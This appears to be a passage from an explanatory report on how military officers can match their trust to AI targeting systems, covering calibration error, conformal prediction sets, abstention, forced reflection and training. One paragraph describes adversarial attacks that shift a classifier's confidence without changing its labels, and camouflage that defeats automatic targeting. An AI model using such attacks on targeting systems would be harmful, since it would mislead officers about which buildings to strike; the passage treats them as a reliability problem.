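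The officer would learn much less from finding the mast if the explanation were unfaithful and the score came from an old map entry. Faithfulness matters less when the reader can test the argument directly. The explanations of the law-school questions may not have described how the model reached its answers, but readers could still judge whether the reasoning worked. An officer who cannot see the intercepts behind a score cannot test it this way and needs a faithful explanation.

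How much an officer can check also depends on the time available. In ten minutes, the officer can look for a mast or ask when someone last updated a map entry, but probably cannot assess a page of reasoning about enemy behaviour. An air defence crew with seconds to act might only have time to glance at whether an aircraft is climbing. A staff preparing a forecast of war for a head of government has time to trace each claim to its source, so a longer explanation could be worth reading.

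The MIT Solve researchers suggest testing displays that give reasons both for and against a recommendation, according to Okoone. For the disputed building, the software could list the mast and radio traffic on one side and the lack of armed guards on the other. The officer could then check evidence that might count against the label. The display could also mislead the officer if it made a weak case look as strong as a good one.

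People may avoid explanations that would help them. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could see an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a separate experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. An officer whose commander wants more targets may have a similar reason not to look at the evidence behind an AI's score.

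## Confidence scores, training and other ways to match trust to reliability

An officer who has no time to check an explanation can still read the confidence score beside the label. The score helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that labels scored 87% are right 87% of the time. Engineers can correct scores that are too high or too low, and commanders can change how officers use them.

### Measuring how wrong the scores are

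Suppose investigators check 100 targets that a system scored at 87% and find that only 70 of the labels were correct, which makes the score 17 points too high. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a system that was right 87% of the time would rarely get fewer than 80 right. The gap also changes the decision, since 87% is above the 80% needed to justify a strike in the earlier example and 70% is below it.

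To measure the problem across all scores, researchers sort the labels into groups, or bins, with similar scores and average the gaps. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the usual formula for this expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b, N is the total number of labels, acc_b is the share of labels in the bin that were correct, and conf_b is their average score. Suppose the investigators also check 300 targets that the system scored at 60%.

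| Score | Targets checked | Labels that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 17 points |
| 60% | 300 | 171 (57%) | 3 points |

The calibration error is 100/400 × 17 + 300/400 × 3, or 6.5 points. An army that accepted any system with an error below 10 points would accept this one, even though its scores are least accurate for the targets it is most likely to strike.

Engineers can recalibrate the system so that it displays 70% where it used to display 87%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) demonstrates this kind of correction on a network that detects vehicles in images. The network's raw scores were too close to 0% or 100%, and the correction made them less extreme.

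Confidence scores need to be higher for right labels than for wrong ones, as well as having a low calibration error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could have no calibration error at all if it gave every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy. If a system labelled 100 targets and got 70 right, showing 70% beside every target would make it perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the 30 wrong labels.

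### Why scores drift in war

In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental target recognition program that had learned from a sensor viewing a single missile at a slant. When the program received data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

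A neural network can make this mistake because of how it produces scores. It usually scales its outputs to add up to 100% across the labels it was trained on. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this scaling does not ensure that the scores match real frequencies. If the invented system has labels only for command posts and clinics, it has to divide 100% between those two even when the building is a school.

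Terrain and weather also affect reliability. In radar images of vehicles, the viewing angle, background and clutter often make confidence scores inaccurate, according to *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training. In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

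Scores can become wrong even if every building looks the same as before. Suppose the 87%, or odds of 6.7 to 1, was accurate in a region where half the candidate buildings were command posts. In a city where only one candidate in ten is a command post, the same evidence gives odds of about 0.74 to 1, or 43%.

An enemy can cause such changes on purpose. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its labels, so anyone who checks only the labels will miss them. Ordinary camouflage can also work. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. An enemy may benefit from a low score as well as a high one, because the system may never show an officer a headquarters that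 scores 40%.

Recalibrating for new conditions normally requires new cases with known answers, which *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) identifies as a basic difficulty for object detectors. Software can partly make up for the lack of such cases by checking whether the image looks abnormal. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), adding this check cut the average calibration error under changed conditions from about 16 points to 12. But recalibration does not restore lost accuracy. In fog tests described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), it improved a detector's confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less well.

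### How well language models rate themselves

Language models can output a confidence level in words or numbers, but on average it is too high. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right.

Overconfidence was worst on the hardest questions. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated their chance of being close. When they had to be within one year, they gave themselves a 34% chance, but the real chance was about 10%. On easy questions they tended to be underconfident. Reasoning models had an average calibration error of 4 points on this task overall, compared with 15 for the others.

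Some newer models judge how likely their answers are to be right about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and a human volunteer scored 0.105, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest.

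A much harder test gave a much worse result. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It estimated an average 62% chance of solving each of the 87 problems in the main analysis, but solved only 9 (10%). Because the model chose the problems itself, it probably picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated. A targeting system that searches a whole city and proposes only the highest-scoring buildings can make the same kind of error.

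The model's confidence estimates for the mathematical problems were still useful for ranking them. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). Scores like these could help a staff decide which targets to examine first, but not whether to strike one.

Part of the problem may be how models express their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error, but this requires access to the model's internals.

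An AI's stated confidence may be least useful when the AI and a person disagree. In the quiz tournament studied by Gor and colleagues, using the AIs' confidence to pick the right answer worked little better than chance when the players and the AIs disagreed. Disagreements often arise on hard questions, where Michael and colleagues found the most overconfidence. An army should therefore check a system's calibration separately for the cases its officers disputed.

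### Sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction is a method that replaces the single label with a set of labels, and makes the set larger when the system is less sure. The designers choose an error rate α, and the method guarantees that

P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the invented system now has three labels: command post, clinic and school. Its engineers choose an error rate of 10% and collect records of 99 buildings whose real use someone has confirmed. For each building, they note the score the system gave the correct label. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and find that the 90th is 25%. From then on, the system shows every label that scores at least 25%. A building scored 60% command post, 28% clinic and 12% school gets the set "command post or clinic", while one scored 87%, 9% and 4% gets only "command post".

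The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their joint probabilities. If the new building is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90 and reaching the cutoff. This holds even if the system's scores are uncalibrated or poor, although poor scores produce larger sets.

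This assumption is less secure in war because the enemy reacts to what the army does. A headquarters that moves into a school after the first strikes does not come from the same pool as the 99 buildings. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the guarantee failing even where no enemy is reacting, both when the images changed and when only the mix of correct labels changed. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss of coverage, but their method produced larger sets. Larger sets can be less useful to an officer, who learns nothing from a set that is always right because it contains every possible label.

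The guarantee also holds only on average, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people sometimes misread it as applying to the case in front of them. If four-fifths of cases are in open desert, coverage of 98% there and 58% in towns averages 90%. A set of two labels also does not show which is more likely, so the officer has no probability to compare with the 80% needed for a strike.

Experiments with members of the public have found modest benefits from conformal sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three labelling tasks. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets, which contained the right label about as often as those three did. People gave the most correct answers with conformal sets in all three tasks. When judging the emotion in online comments,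 they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The model's own first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The sets made people clearly faster in only one of the tasks.

Whether conformal sets help may depend on image quality. In Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 600 people labelled images with different kinds of help. On ordinary images, the sets did no better than a display of the model's top choices with their scores, and sometimes did worse. The sets did better on images distorted by blur, snow or frost. The model's scores were unreliable on those images, but the sets grew larger and still usually contained the right label.

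### Systems that pass the case to a person

A system can also abstain, which means giving no label when its confidence is below a threshold and passing the case to a person. Suppose it labels 80 of 100 buildings and gets 76 right. It would get 12 of the other 20 right, while an officer would get 16, so passing those 20 to the officer raises the total correct from 88 to 92. But the same smoke may make a building hard for both of them to label, and Cresswell and colleagues found that people and models tended to struggle with the same examples. If the officer gets only 10 of the 20 right, the total is 86, which is worse than the 88 the system would get by labelling every building itself.

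A more refined method, learning to defer, uses the past results of both the system and the expert to decide who should handle each case. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites several versions of it. The method needs a record of the expert's own answers, which headquarters rarely keep.

Abstention fails if a model's confidence never drops. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one small model answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 99.9% and was right 55.6% of the time. Every wrong answer would have passed a 90% confidence threshold, and the Air Force's missile program might have passed one too.

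Oktenli, in *Military AI*, proposes limiting a system's authority to the conditions in which testers have validated it. Outside those conditions, the decision would pass back to a person, whatever the system's confidence score. A rule requiring the missile program to abstain at untested viewing angles would have caught its failure without relying on its confidence. But someone has to think of each condition beforehand, and a rule about camera angles would not cover the masts that aid agencies had begun putting on clinics.

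Every abstention also takes up someone's time. If a system abstains on 200 of 1,000 targets and each of those takes fifteen minutes to examine, staff need 50 hours to review them. An air defence crew cannot set a target aside for this kind of review, because the aircraft keeps approaching.

### Making the officer think before agreeing

An officer can record a judgement before the software reveals its label. This keeps the label from shaping the officer's first impression and makes any conflict visible. Gor and colleagues used this design, and their teams abandoned a right answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of opportunities and missed a right suggestion in 3.9%. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the design may not explain the result.

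Researchers often use the same design. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people decided in steps, typically answering once before seeing the advice. If answering first makes people less likely to defer to the AI, those experiments understate how much an officer defers when the AI's label is already on the screen.

If writing down a judgement takes a minute, doing so for 1,000 targets takes about 17 hours. Writing it down can also make people stubborn, because they now have an answer to defend. Gor and colleagues found that the most skilled teams were especially likely to keep a wrong first answer when one of the AIs agreed with it.

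Forced reflection goes further by interrupting the officer before the decision. These interruptions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, resemble the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" of medicine and aviation. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forced reflection reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

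Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forced reflection all failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Perhaps reflection helps only when people can use it to check their answer, as they can by redoing a sum. Thinking longer about a patient's future gives them no new evidence. When a building's identity is disputed, asking "What would you expect to see if this were a clinic?" is probably better than asking "Are you sure?"

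Even a 30-second prompt adds more than eight hours across 1,000 targets, and staff who see it all day may learn to click through it. An army could show it only when the officer's recorded judgement differs from the AI's label.

A commander can also assign one member of the staff to argue against each recommendation. Gor's quiz teams show the need for this, since they usually missed the right answer when one AI backed their mistake. But if the dissenter has orders to object every time, the commander learns something only from whether the dissenter finds contrary evidence. Suppose 70 of 100 labels are right, and the dissenter finds contrary evidence for 18 of the 30 wrong labels and 7 of the 70 right ones. If the commander drops those 25 labels, 63 of the remaining 75 are right, or 84%, which is high enough for a strike when 70% was not. At ten minutes each, the 100 reviews would take about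 17 hours.

### Practice with planted errors and local records

Officers seldom see enough confirmed errors in normal work to learn to recognise them. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer who practises on 20 ordinary cases will see about one error. Instructors can add more errors to the exercises and reveal the correct answer after each decision. They should also include correct labels that look wrong, or officers will learn only to reject labels. Officers need to know that errors are more common in training than in the field, because otherwise they may become too suspicious of the system.

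Evidence that practice works is encouraging but indirect. The share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds of Gor's tournament, but the later rounds were playoffs, so the stronger teams may have played more of them. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the West Point experiment, in which the researchers did not train anyone. One of them, Michael Horowitz, said only that the result suggests training could be effective. Defense One also reports that cadets were more likely than the public to look at the tool's confidence indicators, which helps only if those indicators are accurate.

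A practice session of 50 cases at three minutes each takes two and a half hours and can take place when there is no deadline. Practice may be the only one of these methods that can work for an air defence crew, because the crew has no time for prompts or dissenters during an attack.

Officers also need to know how well the system has done recently on the task at hand. Beside the 87%, the screen could show that the system was right in 14 of the last 20 checked cases in this town. In Gor's tournament, teams could stop an AI from answering one type of question on its own, and the AI's recent accuracy was the strongest influence on whether they did. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so. Together, those eight gained 79% of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to stop an AI came too late, often after it had lost the team points.

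An army would react more slowly, because it rarely learns the right answer. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% in a new city. Staff should then expect about four errors in ten checked cases. If the system were still 90% accurate, four or more errors would occur only about 1% of the time. But if investigators can confirm only one target in five, it takes about 50 targets to get ten checked cases. Nearly all the work is in the checking, since an officer can read the record in seconds.

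### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the 22 experiments they reviewed. They counted seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which one made it worse and six with no clear effect. Because the studies use different measures, it is hard to tell how far these results conflict.

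Many of the measures also rely on hindsight, because they count rejecting advice that turns out to be right as a mistake. Hullman and colleagues object to this. A doctor who acts on the most likely diagnosis has not reasoned badly if the patient turns out to have something rarer. It can also be sensible to test for a less likely disease if missing it would be deadly. Likewise, the officer who refuses a strike at 69% has not reasoned badly, even if the building was a command post. A fairer measure would compare each choice with the best one given the information available at the time. Experimenters can do that because they set the probabilities, but a headquarters would have to estimate them.

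In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibrated trust suits "small-world" problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes, but that researchers misapply it to "large-world" problems, where the goals themselves may be unclear. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the tool's reliability, but nobody had asked whether the hiker needed the shortest path. For large-world problems, Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out what they are deciding and how to decide it.

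A commander could be in the hiker's position. A system might identify command posts with perfectly calibrated confidence scores when the commander's real problem is whether bombing the town would help to end the fighting. Knowing how far to trust the system's labels would not answer that question, and people might not ask it if the system keeps supplying reliable targets quickly.

Benk and Sokol discuss the reply that researchers could use decision theory to define appropriate reliance more rigorously. They answer that decision theory works only once the options and their values are settled. They also concede that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in injury, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

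The objection has little force against calibrating trust in labels, because a building either is a command post or is not. It is stronger against scoring a whole plan, but it does not apply to every part of one. A plan may assume that a bridge can carry tanks, that fuel will last four days and that the enemy will take six hours to react. Staff can check these assumptions, record how often the software gets each kind right, and trust it accordingly, while the commander decides what the plan is for.
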